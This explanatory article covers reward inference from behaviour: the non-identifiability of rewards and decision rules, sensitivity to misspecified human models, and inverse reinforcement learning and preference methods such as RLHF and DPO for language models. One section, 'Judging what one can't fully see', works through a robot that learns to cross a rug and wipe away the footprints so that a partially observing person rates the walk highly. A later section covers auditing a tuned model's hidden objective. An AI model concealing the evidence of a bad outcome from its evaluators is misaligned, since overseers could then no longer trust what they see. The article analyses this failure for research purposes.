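Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough for a learner to infer both the person's reward and how they decide, including which options they know about.

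They describe a decision rule as a function $p$, called a planner, that takes a reward function and outputs a policy. A planner and a reward explain the person's policy $\pi$ if

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The learner sees only the person's policy $\pi$, not the planner (the decision rule that turns a reward into a policy). Any reward $R$ fits $\pi$, because the planner could be one that ignores its input and always outputs $\pi$. New environments can remove some of the ambiguity that remains when the planner is known, but they can't help here, because we have already assumed that the learner knows the person's policy in every situation.

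Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations. Here are five explanations of someone who always takes route B:

| Reward | Decision rule |
|---|---|
| −1 per step and a further −3 per rug cell | Take the route with the highest total |
| +1 per step and a further +3 per rug cell | Take the route with the lowest total |
| 0 for everything | Take route B, whatever the reward is |
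| 1 for each action the person takes, 0 for all others | Take the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for each action the person takes, 0 for all others | Take the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three degenerate. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both the planner and the reward, known as Kolmogorov complexity. The argument then has three steps:

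1. Running the planner on the reward outputs the policy. Any program for the pair therefore also gives a program for $\pi$, with a little added, so no pair can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself.
2. Given $\pi$, a few more lines of code are enough to write each degenerate pair. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. Putting a minus sign in front of the reward and another inside the planner takes a few characters. Every explanation therefore has a twin of about the same length with the opposite reward, as in the first two rows.

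"A few" depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language but don't define it exactly. They also show that the result still holds if the measure of simplicity includes running time. Requiring the reward and the planner to be equally complex would exclude the degenerate pairs in the table, but probably not others constructed to meet the requirement.

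Simplicity favours the wrong answer only if the sensible explanation is also longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and argue for this informally. A full account of someone's biases would have to include, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number sways what they will pay, and why it sways them more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, so the account would contain information that isn't in the behaviour. The conjecture is plausible, but the third step is a serious problem even without it, because a machine that can't tell a reward from its opposite might do exactly what the person least wants.

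Armstrong and Mindermann say that inference needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a reasonable decision. No amount of observation can supply these, but they don't conclude that inference is hopeless. People constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

Evidence about how a decision came about could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a strong hand and staying in against Bob, who is betting confidently. She may want to win money and have calculated from the cards that she probably will, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his manner that his hand is even better. These rewards are exact opposites in this game, yet both lead her to stay in. If Alice were a computer program, her code would show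 whether she stays in when her estimated chance of winning is high or when it is low. But anyone reading the code would have to know what each variable stood for, and the variables in a brain are not labelled.

Ghosal and colleagues measure $\beta$ from how people act when assigned a known reward, which provides another kind of evidence. But this method needs the normative assumption that people pursue an assigned goal as they pursue their own.

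The theorem is about a learner that starts with no assumptions about how people decide, but every working method starts with some. For example, the Boltzmann formula with a positive $\beta$ rules out a person who seeks the lowest total reward. Rawat and Rust note that economists' models also assume rational choice. The practical question is therefore how much harm a slightly wrong assumption does.

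### Which mistakes are harmless?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) considers a learner with unlimited data but a wrong model of how the person's policy depends on their reward. The learner finds a reward that would produce the person's policy if its model were right. The paper treats this reward as good enough if it has the same best policies as the true reward or, by a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

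The assumption of perfect choice tolerates no mistakes, whether the whole ranking of policies matters or only the best ones. If only the best policies matter, the action-by-action Boltzmann model works for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions more often than the others, even if their choices don't follow the exact exponential formula. If the whole ranking matters, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong $\beta$, and maximum causal entropy tolerates only a wrong weight on entropy.

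A wrong $\beta$ is harmless for Skalse and Abate's learner because it has unlimited data and can rescale the whole reward to make up for the error. Their result is therefore compatible with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that overestimating $\beta$ did a lot of damage. The office learner can't rescale its whole reward, because its penalty for a step is fixed at 1. If A and B are the only routes and the person takes A one time in ten, the learner gets $w = 2.10$ with the correct $\beta$ of 1, but $w = 1.55$ if it assumes that $\beta$ is 2.

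Under every standard model, a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can lead the machine to infer the wrong reward. The 2022 analysis checked only whether two rewards matched, so the error might have been too small to matter. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measured its size. They remove from each reward everything that behaviour can't reveal, rescale what remains to length 1, and halve the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means that both rewards rank all policies the same way, and 1 is the maximum. They prove that any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can produce a distance of 0.5 or more.

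The two rooms joined by a door show how this can happen. Suppose the person doesn't care about rooms or doors. Their discount factor is 0.89, but the learner assumes 0.90. It may settle on a shaped reward of 9 for going to room 2 and −1 for each step spent there, which adds up to 0 if $\gamma$ is 0.90. With the person's real discount factor, it adds up to

$$9 - \frac{0.89}{1 - 0.89} \approx 0.9,$$

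so going to room 2 now seems worthwhile. If the potentials were 100 times as large, the reward would fit the behaviour equally well and the false gain would be 91. A small error in $\gamma$ can therefore have an effect of any size, depending on a number that the behaviour doesn't reveal.

In this example, a machine that keeps planning with a discount factor of 0.90 is safe because its two errors cancel. They no longer cancel if someone corrects the discount factor or uses the reward elsewhere. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how much people discount the future vary considerably, so errors much larger than 0.01 are likely.

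They also prove that small errors in the observed policy can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, whichever continuous model the learner uses. Suppose steps have no penalty, one person likes the rug very slightly, and another dislikes it very slightly. Both people take each route almost equally often but rank the routes in opposite orders, so a tiny error in the recorded frequencies could make one person look like the other. This seems less worrying than the result about $\gamma$, because someone who barely cares about the rug loses little if the machine gets it wrong. The distance between the two rewards is large only because the measure rescales weak and strong preferences to the same length.

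### How fast do errors grow?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They measure the model's error as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones. This divergence is zero when the two are identical.

Hong and colleagues first consider continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. They show that for any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the learner's model, but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. This person's choice probabilities differ from the model's only at the exact actions in the data. They consider such a person very unlikely, since real people have no reason to be biased at precisely the angles that someone recorded.

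They then prove a reassuring result under an assumption called strong log-concavity. Plot the log-probability of an action against the reward weights. The curve must have a single peak and bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c$. A small change in the model can then move the peak only a little. If $\theta^*$ is the true vector of weights and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, the expected error satisfies

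$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2\big] \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the person's real policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the learner's model of it, and the average on the right is over the states the person visits. Under this assumption, each improvement in the model lowers the limit on the error in the reward.

This is less reassuring when $c$ is small. In the office, the curvature is four times the probability of taking route A times the probability of not taking it. If $w$ can be anything from 0 to 3, the smallest curvature is 0.07 and the factor $2/c$ is about 29. If $w$ can go up to 5, the factor is about 1,500, because the curve is almost flat at $w = 5$, where the model predicts that the person crosses the rug only once in 3,000 walks. If this person absent-mindedly crosses it once in a hundred walks instead,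 the model's probabilities are wrong by only one percentage point, but the learner's estimate of $w$ falls from 5 to 3.3.

Hong and colleagues also tested simulated biases in grid worlds and a lunar landing game, and a bias derived from real people's demonstrations. In these tests, small errors in the model of the person didn't lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true, and never establish when log-concavity holds. They also reject distance between weights as a measure, because it places a tiny reward close to its exact opposite. These criticisms are fair, but the two papers disagree less than they seem to. When the reward is unrestricted, behaviour leaves large parts of it undetermined, and a small error in the model can change how those parts matter. When a formula such as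 the one in the office determines the reward, errors tend to grow smoothly. Restricting the reward can therefore protect against a wrong model of the person as well as against ambiguity. But Skalse and Abate warn that this helps only if the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

### Biases that the learner knows about

Irrational behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour if the learner knows in what way the person is irrational. Suppose the rug covers the first two cells of route A, and someone with $w = 0.5$ looks only two steps ahead. They always set off along route B, because its first two steps have a total reward of −2 and A's have −3. A learner that assumes they plan perfectly wrongly concludes that $w$ is at least 1, while one that knows how far they look ahead concludes that $w$ is above 0, since otherwise they would have no reason to always choose B. A perfect planner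 with the same $w$ would take A, which would show only that $w$ is at most 1, and the learner still wouldn't know whether they minded the rug at all.

*Human irrationality* tested eight departures from perfect planning, including short horizons, optimism, noise, and an exaggerated sense of control over chance. The simulated people acted in 20 small random environments, and the learner knew exactly how each of them decided. After 30 observed steps, every departure except a distorted view of gains and losses led to better inferences than perfect rationality did. However, the comparison used each departure at its most informative strength, and many other strengths made inference worse.

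A learner that treated systematic biases as random noise could end up further from the truth than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. A learner that knew the kind of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one that assumed noise. This is encouraging because a researcher may be able to find out that people are short-sighted without measuring exactly how short-sighted each one is.

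### Building in false beliefs and inconsistency

A learner can include a particular mistake in its model of the person among its hypotheses. Suppose the office learner starts with a 50% probability that the newcomer doesn't know about route B. After the newcomer walks along A once, the learner gives $w = 3$ a probability of 0.22, between the 0.02 and 0.33 given by the learners that were certain which routes the newcomer knew about. If the newcomer then takes C, that probability rises to 0.98, and the probability that the newcomer doesn't know about B rises to 99%. A learner that assumed the newcomer knew about all three routes would give $w = 3$ a probability of 0.14 after the same two walks.

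This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the learner had only two candidate decision rules, both sensible, and restricting it to those two was the normative assumption.

Evans and colleagues used this approach in 2016 for people with biases such as short-sighted planning and inconsistent preferences over time. Someone who discounts hyperbolically divides a reward $t$ steps away by $1 + kt$, whereas exponential discounting multiplies it by $\gamma^t$. Suppose $k = 1$, and eating biscuits from a tin gives a pleasure worth 4 and, five steps later, a stomach ache worth −10. When the person is five steps from the tin, the pleasure counts for $4/6 = 0.67$ and the ache for $10/11 = 0.91$, so they intend to walk past. At the tin, the pleasure counts for 4 and the ache for only $10/6 = 1.67$, so they eat. With exponential discounting, the ratio between the two stays the same as the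 person gets closer, so no value of $\gamma$ can explain why they plan to walk past and then eat.

A learner that assumes the person is noisily rational would take repeated lapses as evidence that they are happy with the result. Evans and colleagues instead used Bayes' rule to infer the person's preferences and bias together. Their method depends on the programmer having included the right bias.

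In 2018, Reddy and colleagues modeled people who misunderstand how a machine's controls work. They assumed that such a person plans well, but according to a mistaken idea of what each action does. Hong and colleagues report that the inferred reward was more accurate when the machine learned this mistaken idea.

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from behaviour instead of choosing it from a list. They fitted a flexible model of the decision rule to demonstrations from several similar tasks, assuming that the same bias affected all of them. To avoid absurd answers, they either started the model close to noisy rationality or trained it first on tasks with known rewards. They concluded that learning a bias without such prior knowledge is difficult, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest.

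*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* allows for unknown habits by putting the noise in the person's whole policy instead of in each action. In an extreme version of the office example, the person picks a route once, with Boltzmann probabilities, and then sticks to it. Ten walks along route B then give no more evidence than one, so the belief in $w = 3$ stays at 0.89 instead of rising to odds of over a billion to one. The habit doesn't have to be specified in advance, but the model assumes that it stays the same.

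### Judging what one can't fully see

People who compare a machine's behaviour may also have false beliefs, because they see only part of what happened. Suppose someone with $w = 3$ judges a robot's walks by how long they took and whether the rug has footprints afterwards. The robot can also take route A and spend one extra step wiping the rug.

| Walk | Real reward | What the person sees | Apparent reward |
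|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 4 steps, footprints | −10 |
| B | −6 | 6 steps, clean rug | −6 |
| A, then wiping | −11 | 5 steps, clean rug | −5 |

If the person judges by appearances with $\beta = 1$, they prefer the wiped walk to route B 73% of the time. A reward model trained on their answers gives the wiped walk the highest score, so the robot learns to cross the rug and remove the evidence, the worst of the three walks. A learner that fits only $w$ instead wrongly infers that $w$ is 0. Its data include the rug crossing, so it can fit the 73% only if the person doesn't mind the crossing.

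Both learners assumed that the person saw everything. With an accurate model of what the person saw, a learner can use the person's comparisons of A and B to find that $w$ is 3, then calculate that the wiped walk is worth −11. But if the rug never showed footprints, A and B would look to the person like clean walks of 4 and 6 steps, and no number of comparisons would reveal $w$.

A suspicious person is harder to interpret. If they think there is a probability $q$ that a clean-looking 5-step walk secretly crossed the rug, they expect its reward to be $-5 - 6q$, so they prefer route B once $q$ is above one sixth. The learner has to know how suspicious they are to understand their answers.

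### People who are still learning

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* asks what an observer can infer from someone who is still finding out what they like. The observer sees the person's actions but not the rewards they experience.

The paper's weakest assumption is that the person has no regret in the long run. Their total shortfall, compared with always acting as well as possible, grows more slowly than the number of actions, so the average shortfall shrinks to zero. The observer can then do nearly as well as the person by predicting that the best action in each state is the one the person last took there. But it can't recover the reward function, because for any inference method there is some no-regret person for whom the error doesn't shrink to zero. For example, in the office, someone who has settled on route B might have a $w$ of 1.5 or 5.

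If the person uses the Boltzmann formula to choose actions based on estimates that improve over time, the observer can recover the reward. The observer counts how often the person takes each action and finds the reward that would produce those frequencies. Early mistakes distort the counts less as the record gets longer.

Suppose a newcomer crosses the rug on their first five walks, before realising that they dislike it, and afterwards takes route A one time in ten and B otherwise. That steady rate corresponds to $w = 2.10$. The observer's estimate is 1.89 after 100 walks and 2.07 after 1,000. The method requires that $\beta$ stay constant and that the person work out what they like. It would fail for someone who never tries route B.

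### A limit on mistakes instead of a decision rule

Kim and colleagues prove that their feasible reward sets, which need only a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, can work even if nobody in the data behaves optimally. If some weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancy measures is close to that of the best behaviour, and the limits on their shortfalls are small, then the best behaviour is nearly optimal under every reward left in the set. Under a different condition, no demonstrator needs to be close to optimal, as long as together they cover enough situations to rule out the wrong rewards. Kim and colleagues construct cases in which the first guarantee can be made arbitrarily tight, while maximum entropy and ranking methods still infer rewards that are wrong by a fixed amount. Their experiments in a grid world and in fine-tuning a language model agreed with the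 theory.

The guarantees no longer hold if the declared limit is too tight, which can happen when a demonstrator has an unnoticed false belief. The newcomer with $w = 3$ who takes route A because they don't know about B falls 4 short of the best. If the declared limit is 1, the learner wrongly concludes that $w$ is at most 1.5. With a limit of 4, it correctly concludes that $w$ is at most 3, but to set the limit that high, someone would have to suspect that the newcomer might be missing something.

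## How is reward inferred when language models are trained?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, describe this as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, an action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the language model, an answer is a trajectory, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1.

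The learner therefore knows the transitions exactly, and they never change, which removes a problem that caused a lot of trouble in robotics and economics. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible texts of 20 tokens, so the learner has to sample answers instead of going through every state.

Many methods simplify further by treating a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a single action with reward $r(x, y)$. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) do this in *The Alignment Auditor* because what happens many steps later often doesn't matter for a single reply. This simplification also suits the data, since people usually compare whole answers.

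### From comparisons to a tuned model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard procedure, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers.
2. Let this model write two answers to each of many prompts, ask people which is better, and train a reward model on their choices with the Bradley–Terry loss.
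3. Use reinforcement learning to raise the scores that the model's answers get from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting away from the model of step 1.

If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model for the last step, the objective for a prompt $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where the KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the tuned model's answers. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. It also stops the model from giving the same top-scoring answer every time.

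This problem has an exact solution. Write the reward as $\lambda \log \exp(r/\lambda)$ and combine the logarithms. The objective becomes

$$\lambda \log Z(x) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities of $\pi^*$ add up to 1. $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This is the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1/\lambda$, except that each answer's weight also includes its probability under the starting model.

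Suppose someone with $w = 3$ asks a chatbot for the way to their desk, and the reward model scores the three possible answers like the routes themselves, at −10, −6 and −10. The table shows how often the best policy recommends each route:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| $\lambda = 10$ | 64% | 27% | 9% |
| $\lambda = 2$ | 31% | 65% | 4% |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 6% | 93% | 1% |

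Routes A and C have the same reward, but the tuned model recommends A seven times as often as C at every $\lambda$ because the starting model did. When two answers have the same reward, how often the tuned model gives one relative to the other depends on the starting model, not on anyone's comparisons.

### The reward inside the tuned model

Rafailov and colleagues turned this solution around. Taking logarithms gives

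$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x).$$

The reward of an answer is $\lambda$ times the amount by which tuning raised its log-probability, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it is a sum over all possible answers. But a comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Substituting the rest into the logistic loss gives

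$$L(\theta) = -\sum \log \sigma\Big(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\Big),$$

where $y^+$ is the answer that people preferred. This is direct preference optimisation. It needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning, because fitting the comparisons directly changes the language model's own probabilities. The tuned model itself encodes the reward.

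In the example with $\lambda = 2$, the log-probabilities imply rewards of −1.65, 2.35 and −1.65 for the three answers. Each is 8.35 too high, but the differences between them are correct.

More comparisons couldn't correct this error. Let $f(x)$ be any function of the prompt. Adding it to the reward changes no comparison, since

$$\big[r(x,y_1) + f(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_2) + f(x)\big] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

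It doesn't change the tuned model either, because it multiplies $Z(x)$ and every term in it by the same factor, $\exp(f(x)/\lambda)$. Potential-based shaping of the token rewards has the same effect if the potential is zero at the end of every answer. The ambiguity is harmless when a model chooses among answers to one prompt, but it means that nobody can use such a reward to tell whether a model answers medical questions better than cooking questions.

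Rafailov and colleagues prove that their formula can represent every reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. In their tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, the method did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. However, the loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in each pair, so limited data can leave the probabilities of other answers unconstrained. If people compared only A and B, a model that recommends A 3% of the time, B 6.5% and C 90% would fit as well as the right one. The method doesn't sample new answers during training, so this fault could go unnoticed until somebody uses the model.

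### Rewards that don't come from human comparisons

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. Rafailov and colleagues describe work in which a language model makes the comparisons, for example about harmlessness, and people write only the rubric it follows. For mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) credit this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning, citing DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 model. Training with such checks involves no inference about what people want, because a programmer supplies the reward.

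Only a minority of tasks have answers that a program can check. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports that most other tasks still depend on subjective judgement, most commonly comparisons between answers. But comparisons are expensive to collect and often noisy, and collecting them can mean showing private data to annotators. Many tasks already have plenty of example answers, so several groups have tried to infer a reward from those instead.

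### Learning a reward from example answers

Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in an example, given the text before it. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) points out that this is behavioural cloning, which tends to compound errors once the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

Li and colleagues prove that fine-tuning is also a special case of IQ-Learn. The proof is essentially the earlier calculation in which IQ-Learn without its penalty turned into cloning. A fine-tuned model's log-probabilities are therefore a shaped version of a reward that explains the examples:

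$$\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

This finding is less significant than it sounds, because $\log \pi$ fits any behaviour. Such a reward can fail when the transitions change, but in a language model they stay the same, since each step just appends a token.

The reward also favors short answers, because every log-probability is zero or negative. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a 10-token answer scores −6.9 and a 100-token answer scores −69. Li and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the log-probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning. A token then scores well if the second half of fine-tuning made it more probable.

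They fine-tuned four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 examples, then trained them further on this reward. GPT-4o, another language model, compared the new answers with those of the models that had only been fine-tuned, using three sets of prompts. It preferred the new answers 55% to 67% of the time, but only 40% to 51% of the time without the subtraction. This is good evidence that fine-tuning leaves some of the information in the examples unused. It is weak evidence about what people prefer, because language models wrote many of the examples and judged the answers. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier comparison, also found that inverse reinforcement learning had advantages over ordinary fine-tuning, especially in keeping a model's answers diverse.

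Cai and colleagues consider models that reason before they answer, when the examples contain only the answers. Fine-tuning would then have to add up the probability of the expert's answer over every possible line of reasoning, which is impossible in practice. They instead adjust a reward in the direction

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\big[\nabla r(x,y)\big]\Big),$$

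which is the maximum entropy gradient again.

In one method, the reward comes from a critic that sees a question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the model. The critic earns reward for picking out the expert's answer, and the model earns reward when the critic picks the wrong one. The same language model writes the answers and acts as the critic. This resembles generative adversarial imitation, but the critic may also declare a tie, so it doesn't have to guess at random once the model is as good as the expert.

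| Method | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion parameters | Poems, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Reward from the critic | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reward from checked answers | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems. The figures for poems are the rates at which GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's. For direct preference optimisation, Cai and colleagues treated the expert's answer as preferred to the model's own.

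Training with the learned reward works nearly as well as training with checked answers on the easy task, but scores almost 9 percentage points lower on the harder one. The method is meant for tasks like writing poems, but the only evidence that it works there comes from GPT-5's judgments. The critic can also be used after training. Having it choose among 16 attempts at each DeepMath problem in a knockout tournament raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6%.

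If the examples include the expert's reasoning, a critic may learn to recognise the expert's style instead of good reasoning. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore also count the model's own reasoning as good when it reaches the same final answer as the expert. Their bad examples are reasoning that reaches a different answer and expert reasoning with errors inserted. Across three models and three datasets, the resulting reward did better than ordinary fine-tuning in seven of nine cases. On school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters got 85.8% right with this reward and 70.1% with fine-tuning. The reward did worse only with Llama 3.1, on broad science questions and medical questions.

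Fanconi and colleagues say that their method needs no external checker. But comparing final answers with the expert's is very close to marking them with an answer key, at least in mathematics, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from inferring a reward. Scoring only the end of the reasoning worked best in seven of the nine cases, which also suggests that the final answer matters a lot.

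### Recovering the objective of a trained model

The same methods can help an auditor find out what a finished model was trained to do. Inverse reinforcement learning suits a tuned language model unusually well because, if training succeeded, the model follows the Boltzmann formula, weighted by the starting model. An auditor with access to both models' probabilities could calculate the reward of any answer as $\lambda \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

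*IR$^3$* (2026) trains a separate reward network using only sampled answers. The learner sees one answer from the tuned model among several from the starting model, and has to pick it out. The starting model's probabilities cancel, so the probability that answer $i$ is the tuned one is

$$\frac{\exp\big(r(x,y_i)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(r(x,y_j)/\lambda\big)}.$$

Suppose one of two chatbots recommends route B and the other recommends A. With $\lambda = 2$, there is an 88% probability that the chatbot recommending B is the tuned one. A learner that sees many such pairs can infer from these odds that the rewards differ by 4, provided it knows $\lambda$, which sets the scale of the reward. However, training may not have reached the optimum, so the recovered reward may explain the model's behavior but differ from the reward it was trained on.

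To score a recovered reward, researchers need a model whose true reward they know. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used a toxicity classifier as the true reward and tuned two small Pythia models to avoid toxic text. They then looked for a reward that scores the tuned model's text higher than the untuned model's by a margin. On test sentences, the recovered reward separated toxic from harmless text with 84% accuracy for the 70-million-parameter model and 89% for the 410-million-parameter model.

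They also tuned the starting models again with the recovered rewards. The table shows the measured probability of toxic output:

| Model | Before tuning | Tuned on the true reward | Tuned on the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The close match in the second row means little, because training on the true reward had hardly changed that model. A more serious limitation is that the training data contrasted harmless sentences with toxic ones, so the researchers had already supplied the property that the learner was supposed to infer. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which property to sort its answers by.

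The recovered reward wasn't unique either. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of training on the smaller model. Eight of these rewards classified sentences about equally well, but some mainly punished toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this as a strength, since a developer can choose whichever version suits the task, but it doesn't help an auditor find out which reward the model was trained on.

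Bou and colleagues keep a probability distribution over rewards instead. They treat each pair of answers, one from the tuned model and one from the baseline, as a comparison that the tuned model's answer wins, and apply Bayes' rule to the weights of a linear reward. The audit has three stages:

1. Feed in the pairs in several rounds, and check that the distribution gets narrower each time.
2. Add irrelevant keywords to prompts. The reward should become less certain, and if it becomes more confident, it has probably learned a shortcut.
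3. Tune the baseline model on the average recovered reward and compare the result with the original tuning.

In their toxicity tests, tuning on the recovered reward reduced toxic output about as much as tuning on the true one.

The first stage is less reliable than it looks because Bou and colleagues approximate the distribution as if the weights were independent. If insults and swear words always appear together, the data can determine only the sum of their weights. Suppose each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1 and the data determine the sum to within 0.1. The true standard deviation of each weight is still 0.71, but the approximation gives 0.10. The auditor would conclude that the reward penalizes both, when it might penalize only insults.

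### Learning from ordinary use

Most people who use a chatbot never compare two answers, but they do react to the one they get. If someone edits the chatbot's draft, the learner can treat the edit as evidence that the new text is better than the original, just as a robot can treat a push on its arm as a correction. The sentences the person leaves unchanged are harder to interpret, because they may be good or just not worth the effort of changing.

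*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses follow-up messages to train an assistant while people are using it. After each reply, a second language model reads the user's next message and rates the reply as good, bad or neutral several times. The majority rating becomes a reward of +1, −1 or 0. If the message also contains a usable correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the second model turns it into a short hint.

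To learn from the hint, the assistant recalculates the probabilities of the tokens in its old reply as if it had seen the hint beforehand. For each token $v$, the training signal depends on

$$\Delta_v = \log \pi(v \mid s, \text{hint}) - \log \pi(v \mid s).$$

Suppose the hint is to avoid bold text, and it lowers the probability of a bold marker from 0.40 to 0.05. Then $\Delta_v$ is −2.1, and training makes the marker less probable even without the hint. Wang and colleagues limit each difference to between −1 and 1 in this experiment because extreme values made training unstable. Hints are available far less often than votes, but they show which parts of a reply to change, while a vote gives one number for the whole reply.

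In their experiment, a language model played three users: a student who wanted homework that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The assistant succeeded once its first reply satisfied the user in three sessions in a row. The table gives the average number of sessions this took:

| Method | One model shared by all three | A separate model for each user |
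|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory system | 14.5 | 15.1 |

When each user had a separate model, training was no faster than the memory system, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Training was faster only when the users shared a model, and their preferences were compatible because each asked for a different kind of work. Two students who wanted opposite styles would push the shared weights in opposite directions.

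The preferences were also simple enough to check with a rule, such as a minimum of 100 tokens for grading. The simulated users were set up to ask for a revision whenever a reply fell short. A real person might give up and fix the text themselves, leaving the learner with no signal that the reply was bad. They might also ask again because the first answer interested them, and a judge that counts repeated questions as complaints would then penalize a good answer.

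## How can an inferred reward be checked, and how should a machine act while unsure?

A chatbot's users may stop complaining because it has learned what they want, or because no request has yet exposed its mistake. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a minimal example. Someone prefers A to B and B to C, but the machine infers that they prefer A to C and C to B. It correctly goes to A when it can, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the person's last choice.

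The same thing can happen in the office. Suppose the true $w$ is 5 and the learner's estimate is 1.5. Both values make route B the best, so the robot's walks look perfect. If somebody then blocks route B, the robot crosses the rug, because its estimate makes route A worth −7 and route C worth −10, whereas route A is worth −14 to the person.

### What the usual checks can miss

The easiest check is to hide some of the person's choices from the learner and see how well the inferred reward predicts them. This can expose a bad model of the person, such as the one that misjudged the newcomer. But the reward $\log \pi$ passes this check whoever the person is, and it can still fail in a new environment. The hidden choices also come from the same situations as the rest of the data, whereas a machine that maximises the reward will look for new situations.

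Most researchers therefore train a policy on the learned reward and watch what it does. If the policy behaves badly, the reward might still be right, because the training might have failed. Good behavior is evidence for the reward only in the environment where the policy was trained. A stricter test is to change the environment and train a new policy on the same reward, as Fu and colleagues did when they disabled two of the ant's legs.

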